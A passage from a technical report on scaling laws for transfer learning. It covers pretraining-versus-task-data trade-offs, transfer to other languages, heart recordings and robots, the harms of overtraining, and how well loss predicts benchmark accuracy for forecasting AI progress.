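Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer as effective data, and Barnett's formula can be turned into the same measure. The task data f₂ that a model trained from scratch would need, to match a pretrained model with task data f, is

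f₂ = f × ((A + G) / (A × p^−α + G))^(1/β)

The equation in Barnett's paper inverts the fraction and attaches p^−α to G instead of A. This must be a mistake, because it would make f₂ smaller than f and pretraining harmful.

In the corrected version, the multiplier on the task data does not depend on f. Ten times the task data would therefore make pretraining worth ten times as much effective data, compared with only 1.5 times as much under the 2021 law, which has a data exponent of 0.18. The two laws disagree because the corrected law uses the same β however much pretraining a model has had. Leaving E aside, its curves for pretrained and from-scratch models are parallel on logarithmic axes. In the Python experiment, the curves got closer together as data increased.

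The multiplier is also implausibly large. For the encyclopedia at the last checkpoint it is about 4 × 10^16, so ten tokens of fine-tuning text would be worth more than a million times the text in Pythia's entire pretraining. The constant A makes the multiplier this large. With neither pretraining nor fine-tuning, the law gives a loss of A + G + E, which is 288 for the encyclopedia and 320 for the mathematics papers, whereas uniform guessing would give about 11. Barnett's fit describes models with at least 256 steps of pretraining and cannot be extended back to zero, but effective data is defined by comparison with a model that has had no pretraining.

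Comparing two pretrained models avoids this problem. The fitted constants imply that doubling Pythia's pretraining from 143,000 steps would help as much as 6% more task data for the encyclopedia and about four times as much for the mathematics papers.

### Dividing a budget between pretraining and task data

A developer who can spend money on more pretraining or on more task data should divide it so that the last dollar lowers the loss equally either way. Barnett sets this up as an optimisation problem for one task and a model of fixed size. Solving it with the formula gives

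spending on pretraining / spending on task data = (α/β) × A × p^−α / (A × p^−α + G)

The last fraction is the pretraining term's share of the bracket. Without a gap, it would equal one, and the split would be the same for any budget. With the encyclopedia's exponents, 86% of the budget would then go to pretraining. With the encyclopedia's actual gap, pretraining would get only 10% of a budget for which 143,000 pretraining steps are optimal. For the mathematics papers, pretraining's share of the budget at that same number of steps is 71%. Whenever there is a gap, this share falls as the budget grows, because the pretraining term shrinks and the gap does not.

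Barnett's graphs also show the best mix shifting towards pretraining as task data becomes relatively more expensive. By the condition above, this happens because the same money buys fewer examples. The price of an example does not appear on the right-hand side, so a higher price is no reason to move money into pretraining. For long tasks, where each example is costly, a developer under this law would have to use fewer examples or find a larger budget.

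Pretraining usually serves many tasks at once, so the compute spent on it brings more benefit than in the one-task problem. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, divided a large collection of web text into 16 subject areas. They pretrained one model on everything, made 16 copies, and trained each copy further on one area. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a total of 720 billion tokens, their fitted law assigned 340 billion to the shared stage, leaving about 24 billion for each copy. On five specialised kinds of text, the copies averaged 9% lower perplexity than a single model trained on the full mixture with the same total budget.

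### Adding model size

Barnett had wanted to include model size too, but fitting a law in three variables would have taken more runs than the budget allowed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, had examined size and pretraining data separately. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation, and fitted

L = A / (X^a × f^b) + E

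where X is one other factor at a time, such as the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data. In English–German translation with all parameters trainable, the exponents were 0.52 for model size, 0.21 for pretraining data and 0.15 for task data. Doubling the model would therefore remove 30% of the loss above E, doubling the pretraining data 14% and doubling the task data 10%. Model size also had a larger exponent than pretraining data in the other two tasks.

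Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of fine-tuning that use fewer resources and leave the original parameters unchanged. LoRA trains small matrices added to the network, and prompt tuning trains artificial input placed before the text. With both methods, the loss fell much more slowly as task data grew, with exponents between 0.015 and 0.081. Enlarging the added matrices or input made almost no difference.

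This law has no transfer gap, so with enough pretraining the loss would fall to E even with very little task data. But Zhang and colleagues varied the pretraining data only from 84 to 283 billion tokens, a factor of 3.4, and only for the smallest model, so they could easily have missed a plateau. They chose the multiplicative form over an additive one because its average error on held-out runs was slightly lower. But for pretraining data, the two forms were practically tied on both translation tasks, and the additive form did better on summarisation.

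*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits the same kind of law to many types of text and several model sizes. Every model was pretrained on 100 tokens per parameter, so larger models were also trained on more data, and the fit cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of pretraining data.

Three more recent projects varied model size, pretraining data and task data independently. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, pretrained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and continued the training on code or mathematics. Their law is

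L = A × D₁^−a × D₂^−(b − c ln D₁) + B × N^−d + E

where D₁ is the number of pretraining tokens and D₂ the number of tokens in the second stage. Pretraining has two opposing effects here. It lowers the loss from which the second stage starts, but it also reduces the exponent on D₂, so new data helps a heavily pretrained model less.

Liew and Kato compared the form with a changing exponent to other forms on a model with 0.1 billion parameters, leaving out one run at a time and predicting its loss. For mathematics, the typical error was 0.0017 with the changing exponent, 0.0031 with a constant exponent, 0.0033 with a transfer gap and 0.0074 with the additive form. The forms ranked in the same order for code. The transfer-gap form becomes the constant-exponent form when the gap is zero, so adding a gap did not improve these predictions.

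A changing exponent also partly explains the Python result, since it makes the multiplier fall as task data grows, but the change is small. With the rounded coefficients for code, the exponent on second-stage data is about 0.105 after a billion tokens of pretraining and 0.101 after 100 billion, compared with 0.113 for training from scratch. Effective data would then grow roughly as the 0.9 power of the real data, much faster than the 0.18 power in the 2021 law. Liew and Kato trained on billions of tokens of code, while the 2021 exponent applies where code is scarce, so a single formula may not cover both situations.

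Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, tested how far such a law can extrapolate. They pretrained models of 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters on English and Arabic, then adapted them to French. They fitted their formulas to models with 15 and 31 pretraining tokens per parameter, and predicted the French loss of models with 279. A law that ignored the amount of pretraining was off by 3.4% on average. The error fell to 2.1% when the formula let pretraining lower the loss directly, to 1.8% when it let pretraining change the exponent on French data instead, and to 0.7% when it included both effects. This is good evidence for a changing exponent, although it comes from one pair of source languages and one target.

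In the law that Seto and colleagues fitted, part of the loss survives unlimited pretraining, but its size depends on the model and the task data:

E_Δ = E_p / [(1 + (N/N_s)^g) × (1 + (D₂/D_s)^h)]

E_p, N_s, D_s, g and h are fitted constants. Without any specialised data, this extra loss drops to half of E_p when the model reaches N_s parameters, and it keeps falling as the model grows. The law, fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, predicted the loss of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012. But every subject area used was part of the pretraining text, so the law has not been tested on a task from outside it.

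The laws agree about the range of data behind them more than about what lies beyond it.

| Law | How pretraining enters | What remains after unlimited pretraining, apart from E |
|---|---|---|
| Mikami and colleagues; Barnett | A term that task data multiplies | A gap that only task data reduces |
| Zhang and colleagues | A factor that multiplies the task-data factor | Nothing |
| Liew and Kato | A factor, plus a lower exponent on task data | No gap term, but the formula fails at extreme amounts |
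| Goffinet and colleagues | A separate term, plus a changed exponent on task data | Penalties for limited model size and task data |
| Seto and colleagues | Pretraining tokens count alongside task tokens, at a different rate | A penalty for model size and an extra loss that shrinks with size and task data |

### The gap as a measure of how hard a job is to automate

Barnett suggested that forecasters could use the transfer gap to judge which jobs will be hard to automate. AI learned to translate and classify text fairly early even though language is extremely complex, and Barnett attributes this largely to the vast amount of text online. By this argument, a task's complexity matters less than whether a model can learn it from cheap data. Because robotics has little data of its own, its progress may depend on the transfer gap between robot tasks and a plentiful source of data, such as text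 or simulation. Researchers could measure that gap before anyone pays for a large dataset.

One problem with this idea is that the cat genome's small gap does not make genetics easy for a language model. A forecaster would also have to know how much of the loss the fit counted as irreducible, and whether the loss reflects a job's important skills at all.

Leaving out model size is a more serious limitation, and Barnett warns that the results therefore do not carry over easily to other models. The gap shrank as networks grew in the image experiments, and the extra loss in Seto and colleagues' law also shrinks with model size. Barnett speculated that this may be why pretraining works so well for large models. If so, a gap measured on a 2.8-billion-parameter model overstates the obstacle for a much larger one. The ranking of jobs by difficulty could also change if the gap shrinks faster for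 some jobs than for others.

If a gap remains when more pretraining no longer helps, halving the remaining reducible loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much task data, where β is the exponent on task data. For the encyclopedia, that is about 280 times as much, which would be hard to collect if each example were a task lasting days. But this exponent was estimated from at most 1,100 tokens of text, which may lie within the slow early phase that Lin and colleagues described, so the true factor could be much lower.

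## Whether the laws hold for other data, and when pretraining does harm

The exponents of the 2021 law were measured only on transfer from English text to Python. Researchers have since measured how much pretraining helps with other languages, heart recordings and robots. Pretraining usually saves task data there too, but the way the saving changes with data and model size varies so much across these cases that the Python exponents are a poor guide to a task nobody has measured.

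### Other human languages

The closest repetition of the Python experiment came two months later. Christina Kim, in OpenAI's Scholars programme, pretrained six models with 3.3 million to 124 million parameters on 26 billion tokens of English web text. Kim then fine-tuned them on German, Spanish or Chinese, and trained other models from scratch on those languages.

For a 16-million-parameter model with 8,000 tokens of the new language, English pretraining saved the most data for German, less for Spanish and the least for Chinese. Spanish and Chinese were close at that dataset size, but pretraining kept helping with Spanish up to about 100 million tokens and with Chinese only up to about 10 million. As with Python, larger models gained more, and the share of effective data that came from pretraining fell as the dataset grew. Kim reported curves, not fitted exponents, so the results confirm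 the direction of both effects but not their size. Kim also used a vocabulary built for English throughout. It splits Chinese into far more tokens than necessary, which may explain part of the ranking.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, worked on a much larger scale, with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. In most of their runs with several languages, they mixed the languages during pretraining. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number:

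D_eff = D_t + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τ_other × D_other

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language. D₁ to D₃ are the tokens in three other languages that often appear alongside it, and D_other covers the rest. Each weight τ works as an exchange rate. If it is 0.1, ten tokens in that language are worth one in the target language. (The full formula also discounts text that the model sees repeatedly.)

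Everything after D_t in the formula is effective data transferred. It grows in proportion to the other-language text and does not depend on D_t, which corresponds to a data exponent of zero in the 2021 law. The formula predicted the loss of the largest models well from smaller ones, with an R² of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The Chinchilla formula with target-language tokens alone had an R² of −0.99, which is worse than always guessing the average.

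Longpre and colleagues also trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal parts of a target language and a second language. They counted how many tokens each model needed to match one trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If the second language has no effect, the model needs twice as many tokens, because only half are in the target language. They scored this case as zero, with negative scores meaning that the second language did harm. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table of languages from other runs. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, but the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the other helped it (a correlation of −0.11). Hernandez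 and colleagues had suspected such an asymmetry but had tested only one direction.

In a separate comparison, Longpre and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model already trained on about 420 languages and continued training it on one of them. It started well ahead of an identical model trained from scratch on that language, but the from-scratch model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The compute needed to reach the crossover grew as the 1.65 power of model size, so a pretrained model ten times larger would stay ahead for about 4.5 times as many tokens. The crossover looks like a large-scale version of ossification, the harm that pretraining did to tiny models that had plenty of Python data to train on. Longpre and colleagues leave the cause of the crossover to future work.

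### Heart recordings

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the 2021 formula to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They pretrained transformers on 2.3 million recordings labelled for six heart conditions, then fine-tuned them on six other tasks. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six. The table compares the four data exponents they report with those for Python. The last column shows how ten times as much task data changes the multiplier, the factor by which pretraining increases the effective amount of task data.

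| Task | Data exponent | Size exponent | Multiplier with ten times the task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, after English text | 0.18 | 0.38 | Falls 6.6-fold |
| Python, after English and other code | 0.096 | 0.38 | Falls 8-fold |
| Heart diagnosis (CPSC2018) | 1.78 | Negative | Rises 6-fold |
| Heart diagnosis (CSN) | 2.59 | Negative | Rises 39-fold |
| Heart rhythm (PTB-XL) | 1.85 | Negative | Rises 7-fold |
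| Structural heart disease (EchoNext) | 0.42 | Negative | Falls 3.8-fold |

An exponent above one means that the benefit of pretraining per recording grows with the number of recordings. This growth cannot continue for long, since a few more factors of ten would make the transferred data larger than any real collection. The method may partly explain this exponent, because Li and colleagues read the saving off two smoothed curves, which is unreliable where the from-scratch curve is nearly flat.

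The two teams also interpret the data exponent in opposite ways. Hernandez and colleagues took a small exponent to mean that the pretraining data was close to the task. In the heart study, the exponent was large for tasks with diagnostic standards like those of the pretraining data, and small for structural heart disease, which is further from that data. So the exponent can't be used as a general measure of distance between datasets, although both teams found more transfer when the task was similar to the pretraining data.

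The negative size exponents mean that smaller pretrained models saved more data, again the reverse of the Python result. This may have more to do with the pretraining labels than with the heart recordings themselves. Li and colleagues fitted the law only to transformers that had learned from the six labels, and the loss on those labels stopped falling once models passed about a million parameters. Other transformers in the study learned to fill in hidden parts of the recordings, which is closer to how language models learn. Their pretraining loss did not plateau in this way, and improvements in it carried over more strongly to new tasks. Nobody has yet fitted the effective-data law to these transformers, which would allow a fairer comparison with the Python result.

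### Robots

Robotics is closer to the forecaster's problem because someone has to collect each example on a physical machine. Several recent projects hold the robot data for the final task fixed and vary the amount of pretraining.

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot model's average score rose from 0.28 without pretraining to 0.47 after pretraining on 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 after 250,000 and 0.58 after a million. The researchers fitted a power law to the distance from a perfect score. Judging by the last three scores, that distance shrinks by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in demonstrations. At that rate, halving the remaining distance would take almost a thousand times as many demonstrations.

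Videos of people working with their hands are much cheaper than robot demonstrations. *EgoScale* (2026) found that the loss at predicting human movements fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the hours of video (R² = 0.998), and that the robot's performance after fine-tuning improved as the loss fell. *UniWAM* (2026) found the same kind of line for a mixture of human and robot data. But with small amounts of data, the differences between human and robot bodies seemed to hinder learning, and transfer appeared only at larger scale. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) pretrained models on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a video collection and then gave each the same robot training. Scores rose steadily with more video on both familiar and new tasks.

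When loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, each tenfold increase in data reduces the loss by the same amount, unlike in a power law. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because it would eventually predict a loss below zero.

The gain also depends on how researchers turn video into something a robot can learn from, since a video of a person contains no robot commands. One option is to label it with estimated hand motions. Another is to have a separate model infer "latent actions", abstract codes for what changed between frames. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compares these options on three real-robot tasks, with 20 trials of each:

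| Hours of human video | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with hand-motion labels | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| Success with the project's latent actions | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

With hand-motion labels, the last 2,000 hours erased the entire gain. Chance alone would move each of these averages by about six points, so a 20-point drop probably isn't just noise. Success rates on single tasks changed even more, and the rate for a task with a cup fell from 100% to 40%.

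*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that controlled studies of scaling in robot learning are still rare. It also describes a result from the company Generalist AI, which pretrained models on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. Error after fine-tuning fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data, but models of about a billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. This supports the positive size exponent for Python more than the negative one for heart recordings.

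These results are all scores or losses at a fixed amount of robot data. Converting them into effective data transferred would also require a curve for robots trained from scratch on increasing numbers of demonstrations, which is the expensive part.

### Too much pretraining

In a law where pretraining appears only as a penalty that shrinks with more pretraining data, more pretraining can never hurt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, provides evidence that it can. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% worse on general tests of reasoning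 and knowledge. It was only about as good as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, which had half as much pretraining.

The harm began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, more than a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no harm up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so it is unclear whether greater size prevents the harm or only delays it.

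Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as in training time. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. When they then added random noise to the parameters, the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern. Early in pretraining, a model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but later the added fragility outweighs the improvement and the loss after fine-tuning starts to rise. Choosing the best learning rate for each task only partly helped. On two of six datasets, long pretraining still made the model worse at the new task. On mathematics and Python code, it made the model worse only at predicting ordinary web text.

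Follow-up work attributes the harm more to how developers train than to the number of tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining. As the rate falls, the model settles at parameters where small changes raise the loss steeply, so fine-tuning does more damage. In four models with a billion parameters each, fine-tuning at a lower rate preserved more general ability for the same fit to the new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage to OLMo-1B when training moves gradually from the old data to the new, or keeps some of the old data. Separately, *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable in OLMo and an older language model, but more stable in small image models.

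Two models of the same size, pretrained on the same data, can transfer differently if their pretraining settings differ, and none of the transfer laws has a term for this. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss of those tried, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

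Overtraining and ossification both make a pretrained model a worse starting point, but in almost opposite ways. The ossified models seemed too rigid to learn and ended up performing worse than models with no pretraining. An overtrained model changes too easily and loses old skills during modest fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues compared longer pretraining with shorter, so their results don't suggest that skipping pretraining would have been better. A loss of 2% or 3% with known remedies is a minor correction to a forecast that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

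### When transfer changes the exponent

Whether pretraining changes a law's constant or its exponent matters much more. Suppose that, without pretraining, the error on a task falls as the 0.5 power of the task data. If pretraining changes only the constant, it cuts the data needed by the same factor at every level of error. If it raises the exponent to 0.6, that factor grows as the error falls. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 46 times as much data instead of 100 times, or about half as much. Reducing it a millionfold takes 10^10 times as much instead of 10^12, or 1% as much. Researchers could easily mistake one case for the other in an experiment over a short range.

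Much of the earlier theory gave an upper limit on the error with one term for pretraining data and another for task data. More pretraining shrinks the first term but does not change the exponent on task data. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, prove that the exponent can improve under a certain condition. They treat a pretrained model as two fixed blocks, one that extracts features from the input and one that turns features into an answer. Fine-tuning trains only a small "adapter" between them. If some adapter makes the whole model nearly right for the new task, the task data is needed only to train the adapter, and a simpler adapter needs fewer examples.

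In the simplest version of their result, the error falls at least as fast as n^(−2c/(2c+1)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of task examples and c is larger for simpler adapters. Raising c from 0.5 to 2 raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.8, so a hundredfold reduction in error would take about 316 times as many examples instead of 10,000 times. If more pretraining lets a simpler adapter suffice, it therefore also raises the exponent. In a small test on images, a network with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while one with 26 million needed a deeper one. But the proof assumes that pretraining produces a model with this property, and Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to train one.

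Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, studied a linear model simple enough to solve mathematically. In their set-up, the amount of pretraining data grows as the amount of task data raised to the power g. If the amount of pretraining data is fixed (g = 0), transfer doesn't change the exponent and gives at most a head start. Transfer gives a higher exponent than either dataset alone only when g is between a threshold and one and the task depends on a much narrower range of features than the pretraining data covers. With the values they used in simulations, the threshold is 0.51. At g = 0.75, their formulas give an exponent of 0.94 for transfer, 0.88 for task data alone and 0.75 for pretraining data alone. The model assumes that the same underlying relationship holds in both datasets, so it has no transfer gap.

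They also tested the idea on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with English web text for pretraining and Python as the task. With a fixed amount of English, pretraining helped while Python was scarce, but training from scratch gradually caught up as the amount of Python grew. When the English grew along with the Python, the fine-tuned model's loss could fall faster at first than with either dataset alone. This advantage shrank when the models made several passes over the Python.

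Hernandez and colleagues kept the amount of English fixed, so their exponents apply to the case where the theory predicts only a head start. Future developers will probably increase both pretraining and task data, and the choice of exponent then matters a great deal. If task data grows a millionfold, the effective data transferred grows 12-fold with a data exponent of 0.18, but a millionfold if pretraining multiplies the task data by a constant factor.

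## From lower loss to better performance on tasks

Most transfer laws for language predict loss, but a forecast of transformative AI has to predict when a system will succeed at a task. Loss counts every token equally, but only a few tokens may decide whether an answer is right. One wrong digit in a page of calculations hardly changes the loss but can make the page useless. A forecaster therefore needs another law, fitted to test scores, that relates loss to success.

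### Two ways to predict a score

The two-step method first predicts loss from training compute, C, and then predicts accuracy from loss:

L = E + A/C^r

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The first formula is a power law with a plateau, as before. The second is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. In it, b is the score a model would get by guessing, a is the difference between that and the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness. As the loss falls, accuracy stays near b while the loss is far above L₀, rises quickly around L₀ and then levels off.

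Loss is a useful intermediate step because it keeps improving while small models still score at chance on the task. But any error in predicting loss carries over into the prediction of task performance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found the predicted accuracy very sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. The relation between loss and performance can be steep. For example, the exam scores of Gopher and Chinchilla differed far more than their predicted losses.

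The second step also introduces errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used logistic curves to predict accuracy from each model's true loss, so any error came from the second step. Over 66 tasks, the predictions were still off by 3.6 percentage points on average. The error was around four times as large for model families that the curves had not been fitted to as for new runs of familiar models. A small neural network given the probabilities of individual tokens and the model's earlier scores reduced the average error to 2.0 points. Part of the error seems to arise because average loss doesn't show which tokens a model has learned to predict.

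The direct method leaves out loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, propose

−ln Q = K/C^s

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero and a perfect model scores one, and K and s are constants fitted separately for each test. This also gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose that some multiple of compute, say tenfold, halves −ln Q. Halving the logarithm is the same as taking the square root of Q, so successive tenfold increases would take a model from 6% to 25%, then to 50%, 71% and 84%.

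Krajewski and colleagues fitted a direct formula and two versions of a two-step method to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used them to predict the scores of larger runs. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and the two-step versions by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors that compound from one step to the next.

### Translations that got worse as loss improved

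Both methods usually describe models tested straight after pretraining. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, studied scores after fine-tuning, which is closer to what transfer laws describe. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on a mix of English and one of the others. They then fine-tuned checkpoints, taken after up to about 130 billion tokens of pretraining, to translate from English into German, French or Romanian, using either a full collection of translations or a small sample of it.

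They measured quality mainly with BLEU, which compares the words and short phrases in a model's translation with those in a human one and gives a score from 0 to 100. When the pretraining text suited the task, the score followed

BLEU = [ln(K × p^u)]^v

where p is the number of pretraining tokens. The constants K, u and v depend on the pretraining text, the language pair and the amount of fine-tuning data. Isik and colleagues fitted the law to the four checkpoints with the least pretraining and used the rest to check its predictions.

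For models pretrained on equal parts of English and German, their constants give these scores for translation into German:

| Translation data for fine-tuning (tokens) | BLEU after 10 billion tokens of pretraining | BLEU after 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 12 | 18 |
| 31 million | 15 | 20 |
| 3 billion | 30 | 32 |

Pretraining matters most when translation data is scarce, just as it mattered most for Python when Python code was scarce. With the largest translation datasets, Isik and colleagues found that pretraining gave little or no gain over training from scratch.

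The law broke down for some models that translated into French. When models were pretrained only on English and finetuned on 42 or 210 million tokens of translations, BLEU rose at first but stopped following the law beyond a certain amount of pretraining, and sometimes fell. The loss on the translation task, however, kept falling smoothly. German-only and Romanian-only pretraining had the same effect, but French-only pretraining did not. Fitting a transfer law to these losses would have given higher and higher estimates of the effective data contributed by the extra English text, even where the translations were getting worse.

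Isik and colleagues call the failing datasets poorly aligned with the task and propose an alignment score based on how much of each language the pretraining text contains. An equal mix of the two languages in the task scores 1, English alone 0.7, and text in neither language 0. The score does not reliably predict the failures. French-only or Romanian-only pretraining scores 0 for translation into German, yet BLEU followed the law in both cases. They advise fine-tuning a few checkpoints to see whether the law fits, but a forecaster can do this only for a task that already has data.

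### How many tasks scale smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that irregular scaling, as in the French case, is common. They checked an earlier project's results on 46 tasks for a smooth relation between loss and score, one that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) had one. On the other 28, scores worsened as loss decreased, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret or had no clear trend.

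The 39% is a strict count. Lourie and colleagues count tasks with sudden jumps as irregular, even though an S-shaped curve describes them fairly well, because the jumps are hard to predict from earlier results. This is the right standard for forecasting, but it does not mean that scale failed to help on the other 61% of tasks.

They also found that the trend can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one pretraining dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. The details of the test matter too. On a set of commonsense questions, scores went up and down in one project and rose smoothly in another. The two projects used the same kind of pretraining text but differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

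Krajewski and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion five months later. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. When they extrapolated to runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, the direct law was off by 2.0 points on average. It did worst on a set of school mathematics problems, where it was off by 5.6 points.

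The two results are compatible, because the Apple team tested under far more favourable conditions. They used one training recipe, one mix of data and a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A version of their formula with separate terms for model size and data also worked at other ratios, with an average error of 1.8 points. They left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, where Lourie and colleagues would have seen noise or the flat stretch before a jump. The Apple team's formula can also fit an S-shaped curve. They chose twelve well-known benchmarks, whereas the 46 tasks included less common ones on which progress may be more erratic.

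A developer planning the next model can arrange most of these conditions, but a forecaster looking decades ahead cannot. The data mix is the hardest for the forecaster to work around. The Apple team's main mix was 15% code and 10% mathematics. When the team trained models on a general web collection instead, general-knowledge scores still followed the law, but the models did no better than chance on mathematics and code. At that scale, transfer from web text to those subjects was too weak for the tests to detect.

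Averaging over many tasks makes performance easier to predict. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested compute-based predictions on past models and found total scores moderately predictable. Scores on individual tasks were less predictable, though the predictions were still more accurate than simply using each task's average score. This gives some support to forecasts of broad capability. But if the lack of one critical skill is delaying automation, we can't tell from the average when a model will acquire it.

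The evidence that loss tracks ability is better when the pretraining data stays the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of 14 to 600 million parameters, trained in several ways, all fell on a single curve of accuracy against loss for each task. The method in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this correspondence. But it does not always hold. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on tasks.

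*Small-Scale Experiments* also suggests that some scaling laws look unreliable because researchers tune small models too little. For models with 4 to 34 million parameters, no law was visible when 4 combinations of training settings were tried per model size, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. The 2021 transfer experiments also covered this size range, with very little tuning.

### Chemistry and particle physics

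For molecules, lower pretraining loss was a poor guide to transfer. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pretrained models to fill in missing symbols in molecules written as text, then used them to predict molecular properties in 36 tasks. Increasing model size, the amount of data or the length of training, one at a time, lowered the pretraining loss in each case.

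Larger models usually did better on the tasks as well. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, after which the gains shrank and some results got worse. Longer training helped least. Performance after fine-tuning peaked before the model had finished the first of its four passes through the data. Sagawa and Kojima also tried a linear probe, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains only a simple layer on its output. On 26 of the 36 tasks, the probe tended to do worse as the pretraining loss fell.

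The models also kept getting better at filling in missing symbols in the molecules from the tasks, so unfamiliar molecules don't explain why they didn't improve on the tasks themselves. They were getting better at the exercise without learning more about the properties that chemists wanted to predict. Two proposed alternatives to loss, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on the direction of the parameter updates, were no better at predicting which checkpoints would transfer well.

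Overtraining may be part of the explanation. Sagawa and Kojima varied data and training length on a model with only 4.9 million parameters. Training it on 2.7 billion tokens comes to about 2,200 tokens per parameter once repeats are counted, close to the roughly 2,500 at which further pretraining began to harm OLMo-1B. Larger models trained on the same data have fewer tokens per parameter, which would fit with their better results. If so, the findings are due more to training very small models for very long than to chemistry.

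Particle physics provides a counterexample. *Predict before you train* (2026) compared 141 pretrained checkpoints per task and found that those with lower pretraining loss were consistently better at filtering out background events after fine-tuning. The researchers could therefore convert a target for physics performance into a compute budget. They limit the claim to their own family of models, range of compute and benchmarks, and do not expect loss alone to predict performance on arbitrary new questions.

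### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* was an early attempt to forecast AI progress with the two-step method. Published in December 2020, before any of these studies, it used GPT-3's published benchmark scores to estimate how much compute and money a language model would need for near-perfect results on the same benchmarks.

OpenAI had tested GPT-3 in eight sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, that was far too much data for the smaller models, so a plot of score against size would have been misleading. Finnveden instead plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. This assumes that a small model trained on a lot of data and a large model trained on little data will do equally well on tasks if they have the same loss.

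The benchmarks fell into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and each prompt included a few worked examples. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero and the best possible performance as one, assuming a maximum about 5% above the human score where one was available. Scores in most categories improved at a similar, steady rate. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose sharply. Scores had barely begun to improve on a set of questions that people had written to fool language models.

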